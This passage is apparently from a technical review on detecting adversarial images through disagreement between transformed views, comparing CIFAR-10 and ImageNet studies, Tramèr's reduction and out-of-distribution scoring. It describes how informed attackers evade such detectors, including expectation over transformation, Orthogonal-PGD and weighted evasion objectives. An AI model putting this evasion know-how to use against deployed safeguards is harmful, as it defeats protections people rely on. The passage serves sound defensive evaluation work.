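The best-controlled test comes from Kalita and Singh, who wrote down their predictions before running it. They expected disagreement between views to detect attacked images better than softmax confidence or the margin. They tested each of their 14 CIFAR-10 networks with three random seeds, for 42 runs, and attacked 500 test images in each run. The attack was PGD with ten steps, each a quarter of the perturbation budget.

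They also tested the Mahalanobis distance, which needs only one forward pass but requires statistics from the training set. It measures how far an image's representation lies from the nearest class average:

$$M(x) = \min_c\, (r(x) - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (r(x) - \mu_c)$$

Here $\mu_c$ is the average representation of class $c$, and $\Sigma$ describes how the features vary together within classes. The AUROC for telling attacked images from clean ones was:

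| Score | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding displacement, six views | 0.914 | 0.936 | 0.888 |
| Labels and confidence combined, six views | 0.829 | 0.800 | 0.726 |
| Share of labels changed, six views | 0.761 | 0.774 | 0.709 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.723 | 0.800 | 0.875 |
| Labels and confidence combined, noise view only | 0.583 | 0.224 | 0.061 |
| Softmax confidence | 0.370 | 0.105 | 0.023 |

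As predicted, the combined score beat both softmax confidence and the margin in all 42 runs at every budget. It was also much better at finding the model's mistakes in a mixture of clean and attacked images, with an AUROC of 0.87 at 2/255, compared with 0.32 for softmax confidence.

Embedding displacement, measured in the layer before the logits, did best at every budget. The comparison with the combined score is fair because both used the same networks, views and attacked images.

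A larger budget makes the attack stronger but no easier to detect by disagreement. The combined score fell from 0.829 to 0.726 as the budget grew, presumably because PGD could push images further into the wrong class. Mahalanobis distance improved over the same range, probably because larger perturbations move the representation further from the training data. At 8/255 it almost matched embedding displacement while using one forward pass instead of seven.

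The noise view failed, with an AUROC of 0.061. In about 94% of pairs, the attacked image was *more* stable under noise than the clean one. Stability under faint noise depends mainly on how far an image is from a decision boundary, and the attacked images were far from one. A noise view can therefore pull the average over views in the wrong direction. Kalita and Singh did not publish separate attack results for the other five views, so it is unclear which of them separate attacked images from clean ones.

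The test covers one attack on networks that take images 32 pixels wide. Success rates are available for only four of the networks, and they come from a separate run with 20 steps. In that run, PGD changed the prediction on 98% of images at 4/255 and on all of them at 8/255. The rate at 2/255 is unknown and may be lower. Failed attacks could distort the result in either direction. If PGD almost pushed an image across the boundary, the image changes class easily, so it counts as a detection even though it is harmless. An image that PGD barely affected looks normal and counts as a miss.

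### Ten attacks on ImageNet networks

Gursoy and Mansard tested TriScore, their combination of disagreement with an energy score and a boundary score, on four ImageNet networks. Their ten attacks cover every family in the table, with a budget of 4/255 where the attack has a cap per pixel. They used two views, a mirror image and a 90% crop. The AUROCs below are averages over the ten attacks:

| Score | ResNet-50 | RegNet | ViT-B/16 | Swin-T | All four |
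|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of labels changed | 0.566 | 0.514 | 0.514 | 0.514 | 0.527 |
| Jensen-Shannon, single-signal ablation | 0.658 | 0.605 | 0.589 | 0.594 | 0.612 |
| Jensen-Shannon, combination ablation | 0.632 | 0.535 | 0.555 | 0.495 | 0.554 |
| Softmax confidence | 0.596 | 0.614 | 0.584 | 0.600 | 0.599 |
| TriScore, all three signals | 0.621 | 0.720 | 0.631 | 0.659 | 0.658 |

Label changes were almost useless on three of the networks. TriScore did better, and on every network it beat 15 other detectors on average, but it was still weak. To catch 95% of the attacked images, it would have had to flag between 71% and 89% of normal ones. With false alarms held at 5%, it caught 13.2% of attacked images on ResNet-50, 10.5% on RegNet, 6.4% on ViT-B/16 and 6.8% on Swin-T, compared with the 5% that random flagging would have caught.

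The two Jensen-Shannon rows should be the same, because both come from ablations in the same paper, for what it describes as the same score, and both average the same 40 combinations of attack and network. Gursoy and Mansard do not explain the difference, but the two ablations apparently ran different versions of the energy score, and probably of the disagreement score too. TriScore's energy score first subtracts the average logits of normal images. In the combination ablation, the energy results on RegNet, ViT-B/16 and Swin-T match ordinary energy, without the subtraction, to the second decimal, but in the single-signal ablation they don't. It is safest to treat the Jensen-Shannon result as somewhere between 0.55 and 0.61.

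### What could explain the gap

The two studies differ in at least five ways, including model scale, so we can't conclude from them that disagreement works on small models and fails on large ones.

The choice of attacks explains little of the gap between the two studies' results. Both studies include PGD at 4/255 and measure the share of labels changed. That measure scored 0.774 on the CIFAR-10 networks, but on the ImageNet networks it scored 0.572 for ResNet-50 and about 0.51 for the other three. Disagreement performed worst on C&W and DeepFool, but leaving out those attacks raises the better Jensen-Shannon average only from 0.612 to 0.631.

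**The strength of the attacked images** is a more plausible explanation. These images tended to have lower softmax confidence than normal ones, with an AUROC above 0.5 in all 40 combinations. On the CIFAR-10 networks, PGD at the same budget brought this AUROC down to 0.105. Large images don't explain the difference, since Xu and colleagues' iterated attack on ImageNet pictures raised the model's confidence.

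The DeepFool results are also odd. Successful DeepFool images lie very close to the decision boundary, so a detector that flags small margins should catch nearly all of them, but the margin score in this test had an AUROC between 0.52 and 0.60. Either the attack often failed or something weakened the perturbations before the images reached the detector. Limiting the perturbation size too tightly, resizing the images, or rounding their pixels to whole brightness levels would have this effect.

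A separate experiment in the same paper supports the same conclusion. As the baseline for a study of informed attackers, Gursoy and Mansard ran a 40-step PGD attack that ignored the detector, at the same budget of 4/255. With TriScore set to a 5% false-alarm rate, 77.0% of images both fooled the network and escaped detection on ResNet-50, 44.7% on RegNet, 33.2% on ViT-B/16 and 16.3% on Swin-T. If this attack fooled the networks almost every time, as the paper's closely related attacks did, TriScore caught about 23%, 55%, 67% and 84% of the attacked images, respectively.

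These figures are hard to reconcile with the ten-attack test. If the ten sets of images are equally large, catching 84% of the PGD images on Swin-T would by itself put the pooled detection rate above 8%, yet the reported rate is 6.8%. Gursoy and Mansard give no success rates for the ten attacks, so the discrepancy remains unexplained. Without those rates, I can only say that the ten-attack averages may understate how well TriScore detects successful attacks.

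Model scale could still matter. A color image of 224 by 224 pixels has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image, so under the same limit on changes to each pixel, an attacker has far more room to push the image deep into the wrong class. But BEYOND reached an AUROC above 0.95 on ImageNet, so large images don't rule out good detection. No study seems to have isolated scale by running the same views, score and attack on small and large networks.

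**The views** differ in number and kind. Kalita and Singh's six include a blur and JPEG compression, which remove fine detail. Gursoy and Mansard's two are geometric, and mirroring removes no information. With only two views, the share of labels changed can take three values. Gursoy and Mansard's experiments with other sets of views moved TriScore's AUROC by a few points, but none of the sets included blur or compression, so the effect of denoising views on this test is also unknown.

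Whether a detector compares **outputs or embeddings** is the only difference that anyone has tested in isolation, and only on small models. On the CIFAR-10 networks at 4/255, switching from labels and confidence to embedding displacement raised the AUROC from 0.800 to 0.936. Gursoy and Mansard measured disagreement only in the outputs. BEYOND compares embeddings on ImageNet, but it takes them from a second network and uses 50 views, so its success can't be attributed to embeddings alone. Adding embedding displacement to the ImageNet test would take little extra compute, because the test already runs the required forward passes.

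### When the views agree on a wrong answer

A model can give the same wrong response to every transformed copy of an input, even when the attacker doesn't know about the detector.

#### Images deep inside the wrong class

Softmax probabilities hardly change when one class is far ahead. In a two-class model, if a blur reduces a normal image's margin from 3 to 2, the confidence falls by 7.2 percentage points, from 95.3% to 88.1%. If the blur reduces an attacked image's margin from 15 to 8, the confidence falls by only about 0.03 percentage points, from almost exactly 100% to 99.97%. The attacked image's change in confidence is about 200 times smaller, even though its margin moved seven times as far.

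A detector based on probabilities would flag the normal image first, and one based on labels would not distinguish the two. The raw logits would show the larger movement, and the embedding probably would too. This is a likely reason embedding displacement remained more effective than the combined score as the budget grew. Embedding displacement doesn't help if the view leaves the perturbation intact, because the embedding may barely move either.

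#### Patches and physical objects

A patch attack can use strong colors and large shapes instead of a faint pattern spread over the whole picture, so a light blur or JPEG compression barely affects it. A small crop won't remove a patch near the middle of the picture. If the patch still dominates each transformed copy, the model will assign them all the same wrong class.

The only patch results in these two studies are mildly encouraging. Gursoy and Mansard's masked PGD could change pixels almost without limit inside a patch 60 pixels wide, about 7% of the area of a standard 224-pixel picture. The Jensen-Shannon score detected this attack with an average AUROC of 0.671 in the single-signal ablation and 0.576 in the combination ablation, both slightly better than its average over all ten attacks. This may be because the attack tuned the patch for a single position and orientation, so mirroring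 or rescaling it weakened the effect.

A patch for use in the real world must work from several distances and angles, so its maker has a reason to optimize it over many transformed versions at once. Aldahdooh and colleagues describe a general technique for this, expectation over transformation, which follows the average gradient over a range of transformations. Someone who uses it only to make a printed sticker work may also defeat a disagreement detector by accident, because a perturbation that still works after being printed and photographed, like the one on the washer, may well work after a two-degree rotation too.

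#### When the meaning changes and the representation does not

In the attacks so far, the correct answer stays the same and the model's answer changes. The reverse is also possible: someone alters the image until it shows something else, and the model keeps its old answer. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, call these invariance-based adversarial examples. In symbols, with $G$ for the model's response at some layer and $O$ for the answer a person would give, the altered image $x^*$ satisfies

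$$G(x^*) = G(x) \quad \text{but} \quad O(x^*) \neq O(x)$$

Their simplest example is a classifier of handwritten digits that first turns every pixel black or white, depending on whether its value is above 0.5. An attacker can make a 1 look like a 4 to a person by adding gray strokes just below that threshold. After the first step, the original and altered images are identical, so every later layer gives the same output for both.

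Mirroring the altered picture or shifting it by whole pixels doesn't expose the strokes, because they stay below the threshold. The disagreement score is exactly the same as for the unaltered picture of a 1. Making the picture 10% brighter might expose them, since a pixel at 0.48 rises to 0.53 and turns white. This is a reason to include different kinds of transformations, although it relies on a very artificial model.

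Jacobsen and colleagues also tested real digit classifiers, using an algorithm that generates attack images without any access to the classifier. It searches the training set for a different digit that nearly overlaps the original after small rotations, shifts and changes of size. It then copies into the original only the clusters of pixels that seem to change which digit the image shows. On average, this altered about 26 of the 784 pixels.

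They showed people 100 altered digits of this type, and for 55 of them the most common answer was no longer the original digit. An ordinary network gave the new answer for 54% of those 55 and the original digit for the rest. A network designed to withstand changes to a few pixels gave the new answer for only 38%. A second version of the attack, which could change every pixel by up to 0.3 of the full range, changed people's answer for 21 digits, and the ordinary network still gave the original digit for all 21.

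They did not compare transformed copies, and a network's representation can change while its label stays the same, so it is unknown how many of these digits would pass a disagreement detector. But the problem is inherent in the method, because the detector accepts inputs whose responses are stable, and here the model's response stays the same when it should change. Training a network to resist small perturbations could make the problem worse by making the network less sensitive to changes that sometimes matter.

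### A checklist for a fair test

1. **Score only attacks that succeeded.** Start with images that the model classifies correctly, attack them, and keep those that it now gets wrong. Aldahdooh and colleagues define the detection rate this way. Suppose 600 of 1,000 attacked images fool the model, and the detector flags 480 of them along with 40 of the 400 failures. It has caught 80% of the successful attacks, but counting the failures lowers the figure to 52%. Publish the success rate as well, since a detector that catches most of a handful of successes has hardly been tested.

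2. **Check for success at the point where the detector receives the image.** Save the picture, reload it, apply the usual resizing, and run the classifier again. This would have settled the doubts about the ImageNet test.

3. **Look at the confidence and margin of the attacked images before computing any disagreement.** DeepFool images should have margins near zero, and a long PGD run should usually produce high confidence. If they don't, investigate the attack first.

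4. **Report each attack and budget separately.** The averages above hide the fact that the ImageNet disagreement score was close to guessing on C&W. Include at least one minimal-change attack, one iterated attack at several budgets, and one patch. An attack's perturbations can get easier or harder to detect as the budget grows, depending on the score.

5. **Include difficult normal images.** Use blurred, noisy and ambiguous pictures as well as clean ones, and report false alarms on them separately. A detector that only learns to separate attacks from easy photographs will disappoint in service.

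6. **Compare with cheaper scores on the same images.** These include softmax confidence, the margin and Mahalanobis distance. Test the rule that flags high confidence too. On the CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255, it would have scored 0.977 and beaten every disagreement score in the table.

7. **Publish the score for each view.** A single average can't reveal that one view is useless or, like the noise view, points the wrong way.

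8. **Give the detection rate at a threshold fixed on normal images.** A false-alarm rate of 5% allows comparison with other work, and 1% is closer to what most services could tolerate.

9. **Have people label a sample of the attacked images.** A cap on the size of the change does not guarantee that the meaning survives. Jacobsen and colleagues show an ImageNet photograph of a tennis ball and a strawberry in which removing the ball is a slightly smaller change, by Euclidean distance, than adding noise that people can hardly see.

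10. **Write down the predictions and settings first, then repeat the runs.** Repetition measures only random variation. Gursoy and Mansard resampled their test images 500 times and found that TriScore's averages were uncertain by at most 0.003, but resampling can't reveal whether the attacks worked.

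## Testing against attackers who know the detector

Attacks that ignore the detector only show how well it performs when nobody is trying to evade it. A user needs to know whether any change within the perturbation budget can both fool the classifier and evade the detector. One successful attack proves that such a change exists, but one failed attack is only weak evidence that none does, because a better attack may find one.

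A test against an attacker who knows the detector therefore has to check whether each attacked image both fools the classifier and passes the detector. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025), which presents a detector based on inconsistencies between a network's layers, starts from images that the classifier gets right and defines three rates. Classification success is the share of these images that the classifier gets wrong after the attack. Conditional evasion is the share of those errors that pass the detector by scoring at or below its threshold. Joint success is the share of all the starting images that fool the classifier and pass the detector after the attack.

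Suppose one attack fools the classifier on 900 of 1,000 images, and 90 of those pass the detector. Another fools it on only 400, but 360 of those pass. Joint success, the share of all images that both fool the classifier and pass the detector, is 9% for the first attack and 36% for the second, so the second succeeds four times as often. Some papers instead report robust accuracy, the share of attacked images that the system either flags or classifies correctly. Here it would be 91% and 64%.

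### The defeats of 2017 to 2020

Feature squeezing was among the first detectors to be defeated. In *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017), Warren He, James Wei and colleagues showed that an attacker who knew about the squeezing could still fool the classifier with small changes to the input, while keeping its outputs on the squeezed copies consistent with its output on the unsqueezed version. In the same year, Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten detectors of various designs in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*. They concluded that many properties researchers had attributed to adversarial examples in general were specific to the attacks those researchers had tested.

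*Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) is most directly relevant to disagreement detectors. It used expectation over transformation, the technique that can make a printed patch work from many angles, to produce a 3D-printed turtle that a classifier mistook for a rifle from most viewpoints. The hypothesis that transformations partly undo a perturbation therefore applies only to ordinary attacks, which are not optimized to survive transformations.

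The detector in *The Odds Are Odd* (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2019) adds random noise to an image and measures how the gaps between the predicted class's logit and the other logits change. On images from ordinary attacks, the gaps tend to shift in a characteristic way, often toward the true class. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) broke this detector by producing attacked images whose logits resembled those of ordinary images of the wrong class. The paper also broke twelve other defenses. Most of the thirteen had been tested by their designers against attacks that took the defense into account, but those attacks were too weak.

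Weak tests are still common. Carlini (2024), in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, counts more than 30 published defenses that he has broken. He reduced the accuracy of the IEEE S&P defense to zero by changing one line of its test code. When its designers added a component, he broke the new version with another one-line change, and he then broke a third version.

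The first two bugs are easy to repeat when testing a disagreement detector. Some transformations, such as rounding colors, have no useful gradient, so an attacker has to replace them with a smooth approximation when computing how to change the pixels. The original test code used an approximation where the attack didn't need one, and the revised code left one out where it was needed. Testers could make either mistake on a detector that combines blur and rotation, which have useful gradients, with JPEG compression, which doesn't.

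Detector papers are now at least expected to include tests against attackers who know the detector. For example, *GraphRectify* (2026), which transfers detectors from one network to another, uses attacks in its final evaluation that try to cause misclassification and evade the detector at the same time.

### The stability trade-off

Kalita and Singh ran an informed test on four of their 14 CIFAR-10 networks, with three random seeds each. The attack takes 20 steps and tries to maximize

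$$\text{CE}(x', y) - \lambda\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big[\text{CE}\big(x'_k, \hat{y}(x')\big) + \big|c(x'_k) - c(x')\big|\Big]$$

Here $x'$ is the attacked image, $x'_k$ is one of its views, $y$ is the true class, and $\hat{y}$ and $c$ are the model's predicted class and confidence. CE is the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the class named. The first term pushes the model away from the true class. The second penalizes views that disagree with the current prediction, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. At a budget of 4/255, the results for their combined label-and-confidence score were:

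| Weight on stability, λ | Attacks that fooled the classifier | AUROC, clean against attacked | AUROC, errors among attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 70% | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| 5 | 6% | 0.09 | 0.86 |

The AUROC of 0.09 in the third column covers all attacked images, including the 94% that did not fool the classifier at λ = 5. These harmless images have become more stable than normal ones, so the low score does not mean that the detector misses nearly every dangerous image. Since only 6% of the attacked images fooled the classifier, joint success, which requires fooling both the classifier and the detector, could not exceed 6%.

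Kalita and Singh conclude that, under this objective, an attacker can fool the model or stay stable but can rarely do both. The conclusion needs support in the middle row, but the published figures don't establish whether it holds there. An AUROC of 0.67 means that, with a 5% false-alarm rate, the detector flags at most 71% of attacked images (0.67 divided by 0.95), so at least 29% pass. Those that pass could all come from the 30% of attacks that failed to fool the model, or they could include every successful attack. The share of attacks that both fool the model and pass the detector could therefore be anywhere from about zero to 70%.

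At 8/255, the same arithmetic gives a worse result for the detector. With λ = 1, 86% of attacks fooled the classifier and the AUROC was again 0.67. At least 29% of the attacked images must have passed the detector, but only 14% failed to fool the classifier, so at least about one attack in seven both fooled the classifier and passed the detector.

The last column shows that, among attacked images, the score still ranks the model's errors as less stable than its right answers. But many of those right answers are unusually stable, so the errors could rank as less stable and still score below a threshold set on normal images.

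A bigger problem is that the objective works against itself. The attack usually starts from an image that the model classifies correctly, so at first the "current prediction" is the true class, and the stability term rewards views for moving further into it. If the views respond much as the original does, and leaving aside the small confidence term, the whole expression is roughly

$$(1 - \lambda)\,\text{CE}(x', y)$$

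With λ = 1 the two parts nearly cancel. With λ = 5 the attack begins by making the picture easier to classify correctly. That alone could explain much of the fall in success from 98% to 6%, even if fooling a model and looking stable do not deeply conflict. If the objective instead targeted the same wrong class for the original and all its views, its parts would no longer oppose each other. Kalita and Singh say they did not test stronger objectives and make no claim of robustness. Their table is best read as a minimum for what an informed attacker can do.

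### TriScore under a finer sweep

Gursoy and Mansard tested smaller weights and found no such protection. Their attack raises the classifier's error and lowers the TriScore, in 40 steps at a budget of 4/255, on 2,000 ImageNet pictures per network. They scaled the two gradients to equal length before combining them, so that the weight alone decides which goal dominates. The table gives joint success at a 5% false-alarm rate for each weight on evasion, where a weight of 0 is the uninformed attack:

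| Network | Weight 0 | Weight 0.25 | Weight 0.5 | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 77.0% | 96.0% | 95.3% | 70.7% | 26.2% | 24.2% |
| RegNet | 44.7% | 97.2% | 97.1% | 87.4% | 17.6% | 14.8% |
| ViT-B/16 | 33.2% | 82.4% | 86.5% | 80.6% | 24.7% | 20.2% |
| Swin-T | 16.3% | 98.9% | 99.3% | 97.4% | 31.0% | 21.6% |

At the best weight for each network, the attack fooled the classifier on at least 99.7% of the pictures it had classified correctly, and 85% to 99% of them also passed the detector. There was hardly any trade-off between fooling the classifier and passing the detector. The attack needed only one run per picture.

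Had Gursoy and Mansard tried only weights of 2 and 4, joint success would have stayed below a third, and TriScore would have looked fairly robust. The table itself shows why that reading would be wrong. On three of the four networks, the attack with weight 4 did worse than the attack that ignores the detector. An informed attacker can always fall back on the uninformed attack, so an informed test that comes out *better* for the detector has not found the best attack. (The weights in the two studies are on different scales, so Kalita and Singh's λ = 1 does not correspond to a weight of 1 here.)

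The ranking of the networks also changed when the attacker knew about the detector. Swin-T was the least vulnerable to uninformed attacks, at 16.3%, but the most vulnerable to informed ones, at 99.3%.

TriScore combines disagreement with two other signals, so this test does not measure disagreement alone. But its gate gives most weight to whichever signal is unusually high, so a large disagreement would normally raise the total, and the pictures that passed probably had unremarkable disagreement. They also got past five detectors that the attack had not targeted, including softmax confidence and energy, at least 99% of the time. Gursoy and Mansard conclude that TriScore is not robust to an informed attack.

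### BEYOND's own informed test

He et al. make the most developed argument that a disagreement detector could withstand attackers who know how it works. They argue that BEYOND's two checks place conflicting demands on an attacker. Controlling the labels of the transformed copies would take a large perturbation, because the transformations weaken it, but keeping the copies' representations similar would take a small one. Pursuing both goals would then mean changing the pixels in opposite directions, so the changes would partly cancel.

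In the first test of BEYOND against an attacker who knew the detector, the attack combined both goals with the aim of fooling the classifier. BEYOND's AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 0.82 when the attack put no weight on representation similarity, 0.64 with a weight of 1, and 0.93 with a weight of 100. Testing only with the heavy weight would again have made the detector look stronger than it was.

They also ran Orthogonal-PGD, an attack other researchers had designed to evade detectors. It looks for changes that advance one goal without undoing the other, so cancellation should weaken it less. With a 5% false-alarm rate, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 88.4% at a budget of 0.01 (about 2.6/255) but 13.8% at 8/255. At the larger budget, even a threshold that flagged half of all normal images would have raised robust accuracy only to 48.2%. The version He and colleagues published in 2024 includes a second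 strategy of the same attack, which lowered the 13.8% to 8.0%. BEYOND had caught 83% to 93% of uninformed attacks at 8/255 with the same 5% false-alarm rate.

This was still the best result in the comparison. The four rival detectors had a robust accuracy of 0.0% at 8/255 in the first strategy, and three of them had less than 7% at 0.01. BEYOND seems to make small perturbations harder to hide, at least in the attacks that He and colleagues ran.

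The evidence for their explanation is weaker. They found conflict rates between the label and representation gradients of 55.9% at 2/255, 52.3% at 8/255 and close to 50% at the largest budgets. If the rate counts pixels on which the two gradients have opposite signs, as their explanation suggests, unrelated gradients would conflict on half the pixels by chance, and the measured rates are only slightly higher.

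He et al. also mention two unpromising precedents, earlier methods that used self-supervised learning to clean attacked images and seemed robust to informed attackers until stronger attacks broke them.

Nobody seems to have published an independent attack on BEYOND. *A Few Large Shifts* comes closest, but it compares its own detector, RLT, with BEYOND's reported figures. Under Orthogonal-PGD, RLT did better in three of four combinations of budget and false-alarm rate. The exception was a budget of 0.01 with a 5% false-alarm rate, where RLT's robust accuracy was 75.4% and BEYOND's was 88.4%. Under another informed attack, RLT's robust accuracy was only 21% to 23% at a 5% false-alarm rate. *A Few Large Shifts* also tests a gradient-free attack with 1,000 queries per image, to check whether misleading gradients had made the detector look stronger than it was. This check is useful, but the attack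 targeted the classifier's output and not the detector.

### Random and secret transformations

An attacker can evade a detector that chooses its transformations at random, even without knowing which ones it will use. Expectation over transformation optimizes the perturbation over the whole distribution of transformations, so that it works on most draws.

A detector can still catch an attack that works on most random views but not all of them. If a perturbation keeps the wrong label on 95% of possible views, it survives six independent draws 74% of the time but fifty draws only 8% of the time. A detector that flagged any disagreement among fifty random views would therefore catch it 92% of the time. But the same detector would also flag many normal images. If each view has a 2% chance of changing a normal image's label, fifty independent views would flag 64% of normal images. Using more random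 views helps only if normal images keep their labels more reliably than the best attack keeps its wrong label, and attackers try to eliminate that difference.

An attacker can also exploit a detector's randomness by submitting the same image repeatedly. If the image has a 10% chance of passing on each attempt, it has a 65% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. A fixed detector that rejected the image once would reject it every time.

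Tramèr (2021) notes in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that defenses based on randomness are notoriously hard to evaluate, and leaves open whether randomness at test time can make a model more robust. He et al. avoid this difficulty by fixing the random seed, so BEYOND's results do not depend on the attacker not knowing the random draw. Kalita and Singh have the attacker draw noise separately from the defender, which is a reasonable model of a random view whose distribution is public.

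Keeping the list of transformations secret is a weaker defense than keeping a random seed secret. Only a limited number of mild changes preserve the answer, so an attacker can guess the usual ones and optimize for all of them. Secrecy may slow down an attacker who gets few attempts and no feedback. But if the list leaks, the defender has to find another list and calibrate the detector again, whereas a leaked seed can be replaced without doing either.

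Attackers can make adversarial examples that survive the transformations. To detect these, Nesti, Biondi and Buttazzo (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples by Input Transformations, Defense Perturbations, and Voting*, add a pattern called a defense perturbation to the incoming image. They optimize it to make such examples sensitive to the same transformations again. In their experiments on ImageNet networks, this restored the detector's signal.

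This defense is clever, but it addresses only the previous attack. An attacker who knows the pattern could account for it as another fixed step between the image and the network, just as attacks account for a blur. Success against examples that are robust only to the transformations is not evidence that the defense works against examples robust to both the transformations and the pattern.

### Adding an adversarially trained classifier

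Adversarial training means training a network on attacked images with their correct labels. Tramèr calls it the only empirical defense against adversarial examples that has held up over time. It requires more computation than standard training and usually lowers accuracy somewhat on normal images.

He and colleagues combined BEYOND with four such classifiers on CIFAR-10. Under AutoAttack, which ignored the detector, the classifiers alone had a robust accuracy of 62% to 66%, and adding BEYOND raised it to between 81% and 84%. Under Orthogonal-PGD, the reported figure for the combination was even higher, at 94.5% for 8/255 with 5% false alarms.

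That last number is suspicious for the reason the TriScore table illustrates. An attacker who knows the detector could run AutoAttack and keep the combination's score to about 84% or less. Unless the two tests used different thresholds or counted success differently, Orthogonal-PGD was not working at full strength against the combination. In that case, the true figure for an informed attacker is at most 81% to 84%, and how much lower it is remains unknown.

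Combining the classifier and the detector is still the most plausible of the replies. Most of the robustness comes from the classifier, since the detector matters only when the classifier misclassifies the image. No one has measured how much the detector adds against attackers who know about it.

### Tramèr's reduction

Detection sounds easier than classification, since the system may simply refuse to answer. Tramèr proves that the advantage is limited. Suppose a detector is robust at distance $d$ on some image, which means two things:

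- it accepts the unaltered image, and the classifier labels it correctly
- for every altered version within distance $d$, it either flags the image or the classifier gives the right label.

Then one can build a classifier that never refuses to answer and is robust on the same image at distance $d/2$. It works as follows on an altered image $\hat{x}$:

1. Run the detector. If it accepts $\hat{x}$, return the label.
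2. If it flags $\hat{x}$, search all images within $d/2$ of $\hat{x}$ for one that the detector accepts, and return that image's label.

To see why the answer is right, let $x$ be the unaltered image. The attacker moved it by at most $d/2$, so $x$ itself lies within the search area. The detector accepts $x$, so the search cannot come up empty. It may find some other accepted image $x'$ first, but by the triangle inequality

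$$\text{dist}(x, x') \leq \text{dist}(x, \hat{x}) + \text{dist}(\hat{x}, x') \leq \frac{d}{2} + \frac{d}{2} = d$$

Any image within $d$ of $x$ that the detector accepts has the right label, so the classifier returns the right label too. By the same principle, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

The search in step 2 is far too slow to give a practical classifier for a real network, but the result is useful for checking claims about detectors. If a detector has 90% robust accuracy at 8/255, a slow classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255 must also exist. When Tramèr wrote, the best classifier trained on CIFAR-10 without extra data reached about 79% at 4/255.

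Tramèr doubts that a slow classifier could be much better than a fast one, because robust classification seems to be limited by data rather than computing power. Adversarial training already reaches 100% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10's training images but fails on new ones. The slow classifier uses no more data than the detector.

Tramèr applied the check to 14 published detectors, and 12 of them implied a classifier well beyond the state of the art. Three of the 14 have appeared earlier:

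| Detector | Data and budget | Claimed robust accuracy | Best classifier at half the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | ImageNet, Euclidean distance 1.0 | at least 67% | 54% |
| Mahalanobis distance | CIFAR-10, 20/255 per pixel | at least 81% | 59% |
| Noise test of Roth and colleagues | CIFAR-10, 8/255 per pixel | at least 66% | 79% |

Tramèr derived the claims from published error rates, adding each detector's false alarms and misses to the classifier's ordinary mistakes. Many of those rates came from tests in which the attacker did not know about the detector, and in such cases the implied breakthrough usually means that the test was too easy.

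The third row shows the limit of the check. The claim by Roth and colleagues was modest enough to pass, but an informed attack still broke the detector. A claim that fails the check needs extraordinary evidence, but passing is not evidence that a claim is true.

Mathematically proven guarantees fit the theorem closely. On CIFAR-10, one classifier had a certified accuracy of 39% at 4/255, and one detector had a certified accuracy of 37% at 8/255. With current techniques, the option to refuse an answer seems to roughly double the perturbation budget. That is useful, but it is far less than a detector's results against attackers who don't know about it often suggest.

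Even simpler arithmetic can refute some claims. Carlini points out that changing every pixel by up to half of the full range can turn any picture into the same solid gray. With that attack budget, no system can exceed 10% accuracy on ten equally common digits, yet a paper at a leading security conference had reported over 60%. Tramèr found that a detector had been tested on handwritten digits with a budget larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of another class.

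The reduction requires a detection rate at a known false-alarm rate, so it cannot be used to assess a paper that reports only an AUROC. It does not cover patches, because the usual measure of a patch's size does not obey the triangle inequality. It also does not apply to unfamiliar inputs, which contain no perturbation to measure.

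## Testing on out-of-distribution inputs

An attacker tailors small pixel changes to the classifier's weights, so a blur or a shift can disrupt their effect. With an unfamiliar photograph, the classifier instead responds to shapes and colors, which mild transformations preserve. If the wildflower from the opening example has white petals around a yellow center, a classifier may label it "daisy". It will still look like a daisy after a mirror flip, a small crop and a light blur, so every view may get the same wrong label with about the same confidence, leaving the disagreement score low.

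Disagreement between a classifier's predictions on transformed copies can reveal out-of-distribution inputs only if the classifier is less invariant to the transformations on those inputs than on normal ones. The evidence suggests that unfamiliar images produce more disagreement on average, but softmax confidence usually separates them from normal images better and needs only one forward pass.

### Training a network to recognize the transformation

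In 2018, Golan and El-Yaniv trained a network on transformed copies of normal images to recognize which geometric transformation each had undergone. This needs no human labels, because the training program picks the transformation. A network trained on pictures of cars learns what an upside-down car looks like, but this helps less with unfamiliar objects, so a large error in its guess is a sign of an unfamiliar input.

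*iDECODe* developed this idea in 2022 with a network separate from any classifier. Each transformation changes the picture's size by up to 20%, rotates it by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, and moves each corner by up to an eighth of the picture's width and height. The network estimates the numbers that describe the transformation, and the score is the squared error of the estimate, added up over several random transformations. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data, the AUROC was:

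| Unfamiliar images | 1 transformation | 5 transformations | 20 transformations | Softmax confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.929 | 0.957 | 0.965 | 0.879 |
| Places365 (scenery) | 0.969 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.835 |
| ImageNet | 0.822 | 0.880 | 0.896 | 0.873 |
| LSUN (indoor and outdoor scenes) | 0.795 | 0.860 | 0.879 | 0.899 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.726 | 0.780 | 0.799 | 0.831 |

Increasing the number of transformations from one to five helped much more than increasing it from five to twenty. On CIFAR-100, the first increase added 0.054 and the second only 0.019. Even with twenty transformations, the detector scored lower than softmax confidence on CIFAR-100 and LSUN. CIFAR-100 may be difficult because its objects also have a clear top and bottom, so a network that has learned to recognize an upside-down truck can probably recognize an upside-down tractor too.

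On CIFAR-100, the transformations compare better with softmax confidence at some thresholds than they do on AUROC. At a 10% false-alarm rate, twenty transformations caught 51.2% of the CIFAR-100 images and softmax confidence caught 50.5%. On house numbers, the transformations caught 97.1% and softmax confidence caught 55.7%.

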